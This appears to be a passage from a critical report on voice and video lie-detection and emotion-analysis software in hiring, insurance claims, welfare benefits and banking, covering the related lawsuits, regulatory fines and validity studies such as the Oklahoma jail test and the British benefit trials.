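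Illinois amended BIPA in 2024 so that a person can recover once, instead of once for every scan. In 2026 a federal appeals court applied the amendment to older cases, and Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts expected settlement values to fall as a result. The change matters most for employees who scan a fingerprint at the start of every shift. Someone who took a single HireVue interview had far fewer scans to count, unless a court treated each recorded answer as a separate scan.

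Claims closed on October 13, 2026, and Judge Daniel Jasica was due to consider final approval of the settlement on October 28. The outcome of that hearing has not been widely reported. No one gets paid until a judge gives final approval.

### Accuracy and bias

None of these cases required a court to determine whether HireVue's scores were accurate. In Massachusetts, how well the software detected lies would not have affected Baker's claim or CVS's defense. In Illinois, a company that scanned applicants' faces without signed releases could owe each of them at least $1,000 under BIPA, even if its test were valid and unbiased. With signed releases and a published retention schedule, it could scan every applicant's face without violating BIPA, even if the resulting scores were meaningless.

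Neither law requires an employer to compare pass rates between groups, so the lawsuits also produced no adverse impact ratios and no error rates for deaf applicants or people with accents. Everyone with a valid claim in the HireVue settlement gets the same payment, regardless of whether they got the job or whether the software assessed them correctly.

Applicants' lawyers still had good reasons to choose these laws. A discrimination claim like D.K.'s requires evidence of how the software treats a particular group, most of which is held by HireVue and its customers. Baker needed only a copy of an application form to show that the notice was missing. Deyerler had to show that HireVue had scanned her face, but not that the scan had changed her score.

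A long lawsuit could still have uncovered useful evidence, because each side can demand documents from the other before trial. HireVue's internal studies might have shown how much applicants' faces or voices affected their scores, and whether the scores predicted anything about their work. The Baker and Deyerler cases ended before trial, and neither produced public findings on these points.

The lawsuits also can't have caused HireVue's initial decision to give up facial analysis, which it made almost two years before Deyerler sued. HireVue was apparently still removing facial and vocal models when she filed, so the risk of damages may have given it a reason to finish removing them, but it has never said so.

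## Voice lie detection in insurance claims and welfare benefits

The Massachusetts ban on lie detectors covers hiring. Insurers have bought software that sellers openly promoted as a way to catch liars. The best-known product is Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), from the Israeli company Nemesysco.

In November 2003 a company called V, which sold LVA in North America, launched a version for insurers. According to Insurance Journal, V said the software used up to 8,000 algorithms to determine whether a caller was telling the truth. It analyzed people's voices as they described a loss and alerted the operator when it detected a higher risk of fraud. V's chief executive said the technology had reduced fraudulent auto theft claims by more than 25%, but he cited no study. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Research casts doubt on voice-stress lie detection technology* (2004), some US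 insurers reportedly used voice-stress analysis in secret, and New Mexico's insurance superintendent was considering it for a national claims center.

In Britain, the company Digilog combined LVA with scripted questions. Capita, an outsourcing company, acquired exclusive rights to use this package in insurance and the public sector, according to Benefits and Work. In 2007 the government announced that the two companies would try it on benefit claimants in the London borough of Harrow, IT Pro reported in *Voice analysis 'lie detector' to fight benefit fraud*. Officials called the package Voice Risk Analysis.

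### What LVA computes

The Swedish phoneticians Eriksson and Lacerda (2007) worked out how LVA operates from Nemesysco's patent, which includes about 500 lines of program code. In *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*, they found that LVA counts two simple shapes in the recording.

A digital recording stores sound as a long row of numbers, or samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. A "thorn" is three samples in a row of which the middle one is higher than both its neighbors or lower than both. A "plateau" is a run of 3 to 20 samples that barely change from one to the next. Take these nine samples:

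> 3, 7, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 9, 5

The 7, the 4 and the 9 are the middles of thorns, and the four 6s form a plateau. The program computes four statistics from these shapes and gives each a psychological meaning:

| What the program computes | What the user is told it reflects |
|---|---|
| Average number of thorns | Emotional stress |
| Average number of plateaus per sample | Cognitive stress |
| Standard error of plateau length | Global stress |
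| Average plateau length | Thinking level |

The operator records the speaker answering neutral questions to set a baseline for each statistic. The program measures how far later answers depart from the baseline and combines the differences into scores. In the patent's example, a lie score between 60 and 130 suggests truthfulness, and one between 130 and 170 suggests inaccuracy or exaggeration. A score from 50 to 60 suggests sarcasm or humor, and a score of 50 or lower, or above 170, suggests a lie.

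Eriksson and Lacerda reproduced the calculations and ran them on an interview with a well-known Swedish politician. The output indicated untruthfulness, low stress, normal excitement and less thinking than in the baseline. When they swapped the labels on the statistics, it indicated truthfulness and high stress, which sounded just as plausible. They compared the output to a horoscope, because a mixture of mild statements seems to fit almost anyone.

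### Why they held that it can't detect lies

Eriksson and Lacerda mainly objected that nothing connects the waveform shapes to the mental states they are said to indicate. The patent doesn't explain why thorns should reflect emotional stress instead of, say, thinking level, and the two researchers found no research that did. They also noted that Nemesysco sold a "love detector" based on the same technology.

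They also argued that the shapes are largely products of digitization. If a recorder kept only every second number in the example above, the row would be 3, 4, 6, 6, 5, which has no thorns and no plateau long enough to count. Two of the "stress" measurements would fall to zero even though the sound was the same.

This second objection is weaker within a single phone call, because the same equipment records the baseline and the later answers. The software may also measure something about speech. A hissing sound makes the wave change direction quickly, so "yes" will probably produce more thorns than "no", but that difference doesn't indicate that the speaker is lying.

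Even a perfect measure of stress would not reliably show whether a caller is lying, a problem Eriksson and Lacerda raised about voice lie detectors in general. Someone reporting a car crash may be upset about the crash, afraid of losing money or nervous about the call. No known method can reliably separate the stress of lying from all of these.

### Nemesysco's complaint and its defense

Eriksson and Lacerda called the use of such machines charlatanry and placed LVA at "the astrology end of the validity spectrum". They also questioned the background of Nemesysco's founder, Amir Liberman. Liberman and the company complained to the publisher that the article was highly defamatory and contained inaccurate and misleading statements, and that nobody had asked them to comment. In December 2008 the publisher removed the article from its website and promised to print a letter with the company's objections.

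The publisher accepted that the company should have had a chance to respond, but it didn't identify any error in the article or withdraw the findings in its notice. The removal made a technical critique harder to find while councils were trialling the software, although copies kept circulating.

As part of its technical defense, Nemesysco agreed that no "true" lie detector exists, because lying isn't a single set of feelings, but said LVA could detect the intention behind a lie. That is still a claim about deception, and testers can check it the same way they would check a claim to detect lies.

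Eriksson and Lacerda also expected the objection that Nemesysco's products had changed since the patent, so they pointed out that the company cited it throughout its documentation. A seller's correspondence with another research team had also discussed functions and thresholds that matched the patent. This is good evidence about the products of 2007, but it doesn't establish how later versions work.

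LVA's sellers also said that researchers who got poor results hadn't followed the proper procedures. But the research teams in the two main tests had taken the sellers' training and discussed their procedures with them beforehand. One test was a 2006 laboratory study by Harry Hollien and James Harnsberger, in which LVA flagged truthful and deceptive speech at similar rates. The other took place in a jail.

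### The Oklahoma jail study

Supporters of voice analysis could argue that laboratory volunteers have little to lose if caught lying, and so feel too little stress for the software to detect. A jail study was meant to answer this objection, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis*. In *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007) asked 319 people who had just been arrested in Oklahoma County whether they had recently used marijuana, cocaine, opiates, PCP or methamphetamine. Each person then gave a urine sample, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

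They tested LVA and an older product, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA). CVSA's makers say it picks up tiny muscle tremors that change when a person lies. Physiologists have measured such tremors at about ten a second in arm and leg muscles. But Eriksson and Lacerda found only one experiment that had looked for them in the muscles of the larynx. It had a single subject, and it detected the tremor in the subject's biceps but not in the larynx.

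Interviewers with about a week's training judged whether each answer was a lie, and the sellers' trainers judged the output separately. These are the combined results for all five drugs:

| Product and judge | Lies flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LVA, interviewers | 10 of 67 (15%) | 32 of 667 (5%) |
| LVA, trainers | 3 of 68 (4%) | 45 of 668 (7%) |
| CVSA, interviewers | 16 of 81 (20%) | 78 of 763 (10%) |
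| CVSA, trainer | 7 of 36 (19%) | 102 of 379 (27%) |

Damphousse and colleagues concluded that neither product detected deception better than chance. The interviewers' totals look slightly better than chance because they flagged lies more often than truthful answers with both products. But the trainers, who should have understood the output best, flagged truthful answers more often than lies. The interviewers had also spoken to the arrestees and may have picked up on their behavior. Combining results for the five drugs could also create a difference if people lied more about the same drugs that interviewers were more suspicious about. For cocaine, marijuana and methamphetamine individually, neither product's results differed significantly from chance. LVA's results did for opiates and PCP, but so few people lied about those drugs that the researchers advised against relying on that result.

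The software's overall accuracy is misleading because most of the arrestees' answers were true. The LVA interviewers classified 87% of answers correctly, but someone who believed every answer would have been right 91% of the time.

The judgments weren't reliable either. The researchers expected interviewers' and trainers' judgments to correlate above .80, but for LVA the correlation ranged from .11 to .35 depending on the drug. The CVSA trainer couldn't interpret about half the recordings.

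### The deterrence effect

Of the 215 arrestees whose urine showed drug use, only 30 (14%) had denied using any drug. In a 2003 study that used the same interview protocol without a voice analyzer, 49 of 122 drug users (40%) had denied it.

Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect, in which people lie less when they think a machine can tell. The two groups were arrested about three years apart and may have differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a proper experiment. Still, the gap is large, and the software's poor detection can't explain it.

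A useless detector can look useful if warning callers about it deters dishonest claims. Suppose an insurer tells callers that software will analyze their voices, and 30 of every 100 dishonest callers drop their claims. The insurer pays out less on fraud even if the software then flags people at random. Deterrence alone could explain V's figure of 25% fewer fraudulent auto theft claims.

An insurer could test what the software itself contributes by giving every caller the same warning and questions, but generating the alerts at random for half of them. If investigators confirmed as many frauds among the random alerts as among the real ones, the software would be adding nothing. A count of withdrawn claims doesn't measure that contribution, and it may include claims from honest people who found the process intimidating.

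Some insurers might be content to pay for voice lie detection as a deterrent. But it would deter customers from lying only as long as they believed it worked, which gives insurers a reason to exaggerate its success. Any honest customer it flagged would also still face an investigation.

### The British benefit trials

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the British benefits system, funded trials of voice risk analysis between 2007 and 2010. Most were in local councils, which handle claims for help with rent and local taxes. *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) examines how staff used the technology in Aberdeen, Coventry, Doncaster, and Barking and Dagenham.

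A council officer began the call by asking for uncontroversial facts, such as the claimant's name and address, to set the baseline. The officer then asked scripted questions about income, savings and who lived in the home. If the software detected a risk, a message flashed on the screen and the officer heard a beep. At the end, the officer put the claimant on hold and decided whether the claim was low or high risk. The officer based this decision on the beeps, signs such as evasive answers or nervous laughter, and personal judgment. Low-risk claims went through quickly. High-risk claimants might face a second call, a request for documents or a formal interview.

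The trials tested the system mostly on easier cases, because councils left out complicated cases and people they considered vulnerable, such as some elderly claimants and people with learning disabilities.

Staff liked the process but had a low opinion of the software. They found speaking to claimants by phone most useful, followed by the script and then the claimant's behavior. They ranked the software's beeps last because background noise could set them off and they sometimes seemed random. In an example of success that the DWP sent to councils, quoted on the forum rightsnet, staff didn't need voice analysis to be suspicious, because they overheard a man on hold asking, "They know something’s wrong, what shall I say?"

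Most claimants whom Adams and colleagues interviewed hadn't noticed that software was analyzing their voices, so fear of a lie detector can't have influenced them much. Detailed questions from an official may discourage lying even without the software. The researchers couldn't report the views of people whom the system had wrongly flagged, or who had given up their claims, because they found too few of them.

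The DWP's evaluation, which the blog Ministry of Truth's *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities* quotes, sorted 23 council trials by type of claim:

| Type of claim | Trials | Strong positive | Weak positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of existing claims | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Reported changes in circumstances | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New claims | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Results varied widely by location. In a Nottingham jobcentre, which handled unemployment benefits, 37% of the people the system identified as lying were lying (Golding, 2009, *Job centres to scrap lie detector tests for benefit claimants*). Birmingham reduced benefits in 40% of its high-risk cases, while Wealden, a rural district, took action in 12%. Jobcentres dropped out after the first phase, but the council trials continued.

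The borough of Harrow told IT Pro that the technology was "highly effective in identifying fraudulent claims" (*Is voice risk analysis a sound investment?*). In 2008 Harrow was reported to have saved £420,000. That figure was based on the assumption that 132 people who refused the voice test would otherwise have cheated, as would 500 people whom the system had rated low risk but who said they no longer needed benefits. By March 2009 the reported saving in benefits was £110,000.

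Ministry of Truth, which is fiercely critical of the software, uses DWP data that its author obtained through a freedom of information request. In Harrow, officials had confirmed 90 overpaid claims, of which the system had flagged 16. In Lambeth, another London borough, they had confirmed 192, of which it had flagged 29, although a newspaper had reported that the trial there caught nearly 400 fraudsters. In both boroughs, more than four out of five confirmed overpayments went to claimants the system had not rated high risk.

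Across all the trials, 51% of the high-risk claimants whom officials checked had claims that were wrong, compared with about 22% of the just over 5,600 low-risk claimants they checked. Ministry of Truth presents these figures as proof of failure, but they also suggest that the process partly separated wrong claims from correct ones, because a high-risk claim was more than twice as likely to be wrong.

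The gap probably overstates how well the process worked. In the second phase, officials fully investigated 1,634 high-risk claimants and never followed up another 1,390, many of them because they were obviously genuine, according to staff who spoke to the blog's author. If about 51% of the investigated claims were wrong and all the others were right, the error rate for all high-risk claims falls to about 28%, not far above the 22% for low-risk claimants. Investigators who knew that a claimant was high risk may also have searched harder for problems. Coventry and Doncaster guarded against this by not telling officers on home visits what had happened in the first call, but the other trials don't seem to have done so. Any remaining difference between the groups could have come from the script and the officers' judgment, because the trials never separated their effects from the software's.

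In 2010 the DWP abandoned the system after spending £2.16 million and evaluating data from 45,000 calls, according to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*. A spokeswoman said it was "not very good value for money". In its reply to *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011), the DWP said it could not conclude that the system "worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment". The DWP's evaluation praised the script and the training but didn't examine the software's scientific basis, which allowed Capita to keep selling the package. Council workers told *Ministry of Truth* that Capita privately blamed the poor results on the staff who used the system.

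Some councils continued to use voice risk analysis. Bloodworth reports in *Three things you should know about benefit fraud ‘lie detector’ tests* that when campaigners asked 200 councils, 24 said they had used the technology or were considering it. Southwark, in London, paid Capita £2.5 million over three years to help check who was entitled to council tax discounts.

### When few claims are fraudulent

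Half of the checked high-risk benefit claims were wrong partly because wrong claims were common. If fraud is rare, even a much better detector will mostly flag honest people. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 3% are fraudulent, and its software flags 80% of the frauds and 10% of the honest claims:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 240 | 60 | 300 |
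| Honest | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is

240 / (240 + 970) ≈ 20%

so four out of five flagged claimants are honest. The software makes relatively few mistakes about honest people, but there are 32 times as many of them as there are frauds.

Such a detector would still be useful. Investigators would find fraud in 20% of the claims it flagged, compared with 3% of claims picked at random. Fewer than 1% of the claims it passed would be fraudulent. An insurer could reasonably use the flags to decide which claims to check first, but it would be wrong to refuse or delay payment because of a flag alone.

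No independent test has shown LVA to be close to this accurate. At the rates the LVA interviewers achieved in the Oklahoma jail, about 9% of flagged claims would be fraudulent. At the trainers' rates, only about 2% would be, and the insurer would do better to pick claims at random.

### Clearspeed's yes-or-no questions

Insurers can buy a newer kind of voice screening from Clearspeed, an American company that first developed its technology to vet local people working with US forces overseas. Claimants answer a few automated questions with yes or no. Clearspeed's *5 Ways a New Approach To Voice Analytics Accelerates Claims Payouts* (2022) gives examples such as whether they know where a lost item is and whether they have deliberately given false information about the claim. Clearspeed's customers include the British motor insurer Abacai, according to the vendor case study *Abacai Group fast-tracks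 low-risk claims and validates high-risk fraud with Clearspeed*.

Scott Moore, a Clearspeed executive, described the company's method in *Voice Screening* (2026), a promotional article by Business Intelligence Group, which had given Clearspeed an award. The system needs 300 milliseconds of speech, about as long as a spoken "yes". It looks for vocal changes that Moore attributes to an involuntary fight-or-flight reaction, and it rates each person green, yellow or red. Usually about 90% are rated green, and the insurer can process their claims quickly.

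Moore said Clearspeed's test isn't traditional lie detection and doesn't read emotions. In Insurance Times' *Clearspeed’s metal detector approach to claims fraud*, the company compares it to an airport metal detector, which picks out people for a second check without accusing them. That is a sensible way to use an imperfect test, but an honest claimant has no easy way to explain why a "no" sounded tense, as a traveler can explain an alarm by showing the guard a belt buckle.

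Clearspeed claims 97% accuracy. According to Moore, the company measured this against US Defense Department data, and the figure refers to detecting the biological reaction. He added that the system always detects whether the reaction is present, and that the only variable is what triggered it. But an insurer needs to know what triggered the reaction. A claimant may react because of guilt, grief or a bad memory of the accident, so a system could detect the reaction perfectly and still be poor at finding fraud.

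Even if the software correctly classified 97% of both fraudulent and honest claims, it would flag 291 fraudulent claims and 291 honest ones in the example above, so half of the flagged claimants would be honest. The flagged claims would be about 6% of the total. Clearspeed's system usually gives about 10% of people a yellow or red rating, so it either flags a larger share of honest people or is used on groups in which fraud is more common.

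Moore suggested the second explanation. He said an insurer that assumes 3% of its claims are fraudulent may learn from Clearspeed that the true figure is closer to 10%. He didn't say how anyone had confirmed the higher figure. If the 10% comes from counting flags, the reasoning is circular because it assumes the flags are right.

Clearspeed also presents withdrawn claims as evidence of success. In one pilot with a car insurer, withdrawals rose substantially when customers had to answer the voice questionnaire. The deterrence effect could produce that result whatever software the insurer used, even if it used no software at all.

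The fairness claims are just as hard to check. Moore reported that the system worked equally well across age, gender, ethnicity and education, but the article gives no sample sizes or error rates. Business Reporter's sponsored article *With claims fraud on the rise, AI-powered voice analytics are helping insurers* calls the process "entirely objective and unbiased" without citing a test. Asking everyone the same questions makes the process consistent, but the software could still misread people who stutter or have a voice disorder.

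No independent test of Clearspeed's accuracy appears to be public. LVA's failures don't prove that Clearspeed's system fails too, since it may measure something different. An insurer that uses Clearspeed could test it by having investigators who don't know the ratings examine a random sample of green-rated claims as thoroughly as the red-rated ones.

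## Lemonade's video claims

Clearspeed advertises that its software screens claimants' voices. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells policies through an app, advertised in May 2021 that its software looked for signs of fraud in customers' videos. It withdrew the statement two days later.

A Lemonade customer whose laptop is stolen reports the theft to a chatbot called AI Jim and records a phone video explaining what happened. The bot pays some claims in as little as three seconds, according to the company's IPO filing (Lemonade, 2020).

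### The posts and the reply

On May 24, 2021, Lemonade published a series of Twitter posts about using data to lower its loss ratio, the share of premium income it pays out in claims. In one post, which Input quoted, Lemonade wrote of the claim videos, "Our AI carefully analyzes these videos for signs of fraud." It added that the AI could pick up "non-verbal cues" that traditional insurers missed because they had no digital claims process.

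Many readers took this to mean emotion recognition. *Insurance firm Lemonade backtracks on claims it uses A.I* (Vanian, 2021) reported that some compared it to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from bumps on the skull. Others accused Lemonade of racial discrimination, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2021).

Lemonade deleted the posts on May 26 and published a reply. It said that "non-verbal cues" had been a bad choice of words for facial recognition, which it used to flag claims that the same person had submitted under different identities. Human investigators then reviewed those claims. The company denied using emotion recognition and said it had never let AI reject a claim automatically. It also said that nobody could deduce fraudulent intentions from facial features, accents or emotions. Tim Bixby, its chief financial officer, called such inferences "easily flawed"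 in an interview for Claims Journal's *Lemonade’s Tweet About AI-Driven Fraud Detection Sparks Public Relations Crisis* (2021).

The remark about traditional insurers makes this explanation more plausible, because an insurer that takes claims by phone has no faces to compare. But "cues" usually means behavior, and few people would use the word for a match between two faces. Luke Stark, a professor who studies software that judges people by their appearance, told Vice that companies are always tempted to brag about doing something new. Lemonade may have described an ordinary identity check in a way that made it sound more advanced.

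Lemonade's reply included two other reasons for asking for a video. Customers could describe a loss in their own words, and people might lie less while watching themselves on a selfie camera. Lemonade attributed the second idea to behavioral economics but named no study. If the idea is right, seeing oneself on camera is another deterrent that doesn't depend on the software. Lemonade could test this by hiding the camera preview from half its claimants and comparing how many claims in each group turned out to be false.

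### Errors in matching faces

Even software that only matches faces can produce many false alarms when a company compares a lot of them. In the lawsuit that followed, the customers' lawyers estimated that more than 110,000 people had filed video claims in about two years, according to Shaak, in *AI-Driven Insurer Lemonade Illegally Captures Ill. Residents’ Biometric Data, Class Action Alleges*. Comparing each of 110,000 faces with all the others takes

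110,000 × 109,999 / 2 ≈ 6 billion comparisons

If the software wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, it would still produce about 6,000 false matches. An investigator could dismiss most of them by watching both videos. Even a correct match can be innocent, for example if a customer filed one claim before marriage and another afterward under a new surname. Lemonade hasn't published an error rate or said how many comparisons the software made.

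### What Lemonade told investors

Input wrote at the time that the reply contradicted Lemonade's securities filings. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the company's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*), which it filed months later, and its annual report for 2022.

| Question | Reply of May 2021 | Annual reports |
|---|---|---|
| Can software reject a claim? | Never | 2021: the bot resolves about a third of claims, "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention". 2022: it commonly pays or declines claims within seconds |
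| Does a customer's behavior affect how Lemonade treats them? | No | 2021: Lemonade mines records of customers' interactions for correlations with claims, and claims staff see "behavior patterns" |
| What is the video for? | Explaining the loss, discouraging lies and catching people who claim under several identities | 2022: "to enhance the claim review process" |

The first contradiction may result from what Lemonade means by AI. A program can use simple arithmetic, without machine learning, to decline a claim for a $200 phone because the policy has a $250 deductible. In its reply, Lemonade objected to AI because it is unpredictable and can be biased, so the company may not have been counting fixed rules like this one. But Lemonade calls its bot AI Jim, and a customer who read that AI never rejects claims would reasonably have thought that a person made every rejection.

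The second contradiction is harder to explain. The 2021 report's examples of useful signals include whether customers read the policy before signing and whether they seem to buy on impulse. The reply may have been referring only to behavior in the videos, but it said Lemonade didn't treat users differently based on any of their behavior.

I would give the filings more weight than the posts, since a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But the filings are still partly promotional, and they are vague about how Lemonade detects fraud. Lemonade says its fraud software, Forensic Graph, "tracks untold signals" and finds links that humans might miss. It doesn't list the signals, so we can't tell from this description whether the software analyzes facial expressions in the videos or ignores the videos entirely.

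Most of the "data points" that Lemonade's posts boasted of collecting about its customers probably had nothing to do with faces. The posts put the number at more than 1,600, according to Carlton Fields, a law firm. The customers' lawyers linked that number to the claim videos, which makes it sound like a detailed scan of the face. But the 2021 report gives a similar figure, close to 1,700, for the chat in which someone buys home insurance.

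Lemonade's report for 2025 says the company automated about 55% of claims and still asked customers for a video. Its description of AI Jim no longer mentions declining claims. Lemonade may have changed the system or only the wording.

### The $4 million settlement

In the reply, Lemonade said publicly that it used facial recognition on customers' videos, which created a legal problem because BIPA requires written consent for face scans. A class action filed in Cook County on July 15, 2021, quoted the reply as evidence. HireVue had argued that it didn't use its scans to identify anyone, but that defense was of little use to Lemonade, which had described its system as a way of identifying people.

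Lemonade agreed in 2022 to pay $4 million to settle this suit and several others. The settlement covered US policyholders who had first reported a loss by video between June 25, 2019, and May 27, 2021. Shaak summarizes how the customers' lawyers proposed to divide the money in a memo to the court dated May 17, 2022:

| Group | Estimated members | Share of the fund | Average per member, before fees |
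|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 5,000 | $3 million | $600 |
| Other states | 105,000 to 110,000 | $1 million | $9 to $10 |

The second row gives a range because two accounts of the court papers disagree. Shaak puts the whole class at more than 110,000 people, while Top Class Actions puts the number outside Illinois at 110,000. The averages assume that everyone filed a claim. Only people with valid claims would be paid, so their shares could be larger, although legal fees and expenses came out of the fund first.

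An Illinois customer's average share was more than 60 times that of a customer elsewhere who had recorded the same kind of video. Only Illinois residents could claim damages under BIPA. The lawyers told the court that settlements of other privacy claims often pay consumers nothing.

The settlement class included anyone whose video could have given Lemonade biometric data, so being in the class does not prove that software scanned a member's face.

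According to the memo, Lemonade had stopped collecting biometric data by May 27, 2021, the day after its reply. It agreed to delete the data it had collected from class members and to comply with BIPA if it started collecting again, but it could still ask for videos. Top Class Actions reports that the deletion was due within a week of final approval and that Lemonade admitted no wrongdoing. The court gave final approval in August 2022, according to *Lemonade Insurance $4M Biometric Privacy Settlement*, a page on a class action listings website.

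These terms support Lemonade's statement that it was using facial recognition. They don't show whether the software also looked for nervousness or other behavior, because the customers didn't need to prove that to win under BIPA.

### Why outsiders couldn't check

The reporters who tested Retorio could submit hundreds of clips and compare the scores. Nobody outside Lemonade could safely do the same, because inventing a theft to send the company test videos might be insurance fraud. A customer with a real loss normally files one claim and learns whether Lemonade paid it, but not which alerts the software raised. The public therefore had only the company's statements, which conflicted. Deleting the biometric data protected customers, but it may have destroyed some of the evidence.

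An insurance regulator can demand more. The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Verified Report* (June 2022) gives the results of an examination of Lemonade. Such examinations normally look at how an insurer treats its customers, and this one covered January 2019 to March 2022, which includes the whole settlement period. But the published report consists of figures on car insurance, which Lemonade had only begun selling in December 2021. It lists six liability claims and four damage claims, and it doesn't mention videos or AI.

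New York's regulator finished an examination of Lemonade's finances in June 2020, almost a year before the posts. Lemonade disclosed in its 2021 report that other states had also examined or investigated it, but did not name the states or the subjects. Neither the Illinois report nor the New York examination shows what the software did with the videos, and it is unclear whether any other insurance department investigated this.

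An examiner could have settled the question fairly quickly by processing a sample of past claims twice, once with their videos and once with the videos blanked out. Lemonade would have had to supply the claims and the software it was running on May 24, 2021. If only the alerts for matching faces disappeared when the videos were blanked out, Lemonade's reply was accurate. If other fraud alerts also disappeared, the software was using something else in the videos.

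### Voice as a health signal

Recordings could also interest insurers before anyone makes a claim. Underwriting means deciding whom to insure and at what price, and in life insurance both depend heavily on health. According to its report for 2022, Lemonade offered up to $1.5 million of life insurance to people aged 18 to 60 who answered some basic health questions, with no medical exam or lab test. An insurer that skips the exam might hope to detect illness or smoking from an applicant's voice instead.

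Lemonade has not been shown to base life insurance premiums on applicants' voices. Its reports for 2022 and 2025 describe how people apply for life insurance, and neither mentions recording or analyzing their voices. By 2025, applicants got an estimate from Lemonade and then completed the application with another insurer, Legal & General. If a different insurer announced a pilot of voice-based pricing, or a vendor started selling a product for it, that wouldn't be evidence that anyone's premium had depended on their voice.

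A study showing that patients sound different from healthy people would be a weak basis for setting prices. Voices change with age, so a voice score could predict deaths fairly well just by estimating the applicant's age, which the insurer already knows. The score would be useful only if it improved a prediction that already used age and the answers to the health questions.

Testing that against actual deaths would take a long time. If one in 1,000 young applicants dies each year, an insurer that recorded 10,000 of them would have about 100 deaths to study after ten years, and by then the phones and software would have changed. Smoking is easier to check. The insurer could compare the software's results with a lab test for nicotine, as researchers at the Oklahoma jail compared LVA's output with urine samples. If the software did well, the insurer could use it to choose which applicants to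 send for a lab test. Raising the price based on voice alone would penalize people who are naturally hoarse but have never smoked.

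## Voice analysis in banks and lending

No regulator appears to have published findings on what Lemonade's software did with its customers' videos. Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH, investigated a bank's use of software to analyze customers' voices and fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) in 2022. The bank used the software to find unhappy customers, not to decide who got a loan. There is much less evidence about lenders that score borrowers by voice, and most of it comes from companies that sell or develop such software.

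### Budapest Bank's customer calls

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls, and software analyzed the new recordings every night. The European Data Protection Board's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarizes in English the decision to fine the bank. The software searched each call for keywords and guessed the customer's emotional state. It also measured silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of speech, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back.

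Mistakes usually had mild consequences. A contented customer might get an unnecessary call, and an angry one who spoke calmly might not get a useful one. But customers didn't know the bank was analyzing their voices. Its privacy notice mentioned only quality assurance and complaint prevention and gave no real information about voice analysis, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. The bank admitted it hadn't told callers about the AI and said doing so would have made the introduction to each call too long. Customers also had no technical way to object, and the bank knew this when it planned the system.

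The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a legal basis for using personal data. One such basis is the person's consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and the person's interests don't outweigh the company's. Budapest Bank relied on its interest in keeping customers and working efficiently.

NAIH rejected this argument because the bank had concluded that the analysis was necessary for its purposes without weighing those purposes against the effect on customers, as DLA Piper's *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* (2022) explains. The bank rated the analysis as high-risk in its own impact assessment but offered no substantial way to reduce the risk. It listed informing customers and letting them object as safeguards, but provided neither in practice. NAIH added that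 a company can't rely on legitimate interest just because no other legal basis applies. CMS points out that customers need to know about the analysis in advance, because a right to object is useless once the software has finished.

Lewis Silkin reports that the authority also considered emotion recognition too inadequate to achieve the bank's aims in a way proportionate to customers' rights. The English summary gives no error rate for the software's assessments of callers' moods. The bank could have measured it by calling back a random sample of customers along with the flagged ones and asking them all how satisfied they had been.

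NAIH ordered the bank to stop analyzing customers' emotions and allowed it to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. The bank had also analyzed its employees' voices to measure their performance, and NAIH told it to limit this analysis to what was necessary and to inform employees properly. The law firms disagree about whether a bank could analyze emotions without consent. DLA Piper writes that NAIH accepted only free and informed consent as a basis for doing so. CMS writes that NAIH merely hinted at this and didn't rule the AI analysis of calls unlawful in itself. According to CMS, the fine is still the highest that Hungary has imposed under the GDPR.

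NAIH treated the ranking as automated decision-making, even though employees chose whom to call, because the ranking influenced them. Lewis Silkin questioned this, since Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EDPB summary doesn't list Article 22 among the provisions the bank broke, so the fine doesn't seem to have depended on it. If other authorities took NAIH's view, a lender couldn't avoid the restriction just by having a loan officer look at the voice score. The EU's newer AI Act also classifies credit scoring as high-risk.

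### The Korean study of defaulters

*Determining Personal Credit Rating through Voice Analysis* (Lee, 2021) is the academic study that most directly addresses lending. It covers peer-to-peer lending, where a website matches borrowers with people willing to fund their loans. Late payments on Korean sites had risen from 0.42% at the end of 2016 to 9.32% in January 2020. Lee wanted to know whether lenders could identify borrowers who never meant to repay. Experienced loan counselors could reportedly recognize these borrowers by how they said "yes".

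The recordings were a savings bank's phone calls with borrowers who had defaulted within three months, some from before the bank approved the loan and some from after the default. Lee analyzed the voices of 15 men and women, mostly in their 40s and 50s, concentrating on how quickly and how widely their pitch changed. Lee compared answers that had turned out to be false with true answers from the same group, and also compared a borrower's "yes" before default with the same borrower's "yes" afterward. Lee reported differences in both pitch measurements and concluded that lenders could use them to predict default.

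That conclusion doesn't follow. A lender needs to distinguish future defaulters from people who will repay, but Lee's description of the data covers only defaulters. Lee mentions a comparison with people who had no credit problems in the conclusion, but doesn't say who they were or how many there were. The before-and-after comparison doesn't help a lender either, because the second recording doesn't exist yet when the lender decides on a loan. People who have just defaulted also have good reason to sound different, whatever they intended when they applied.

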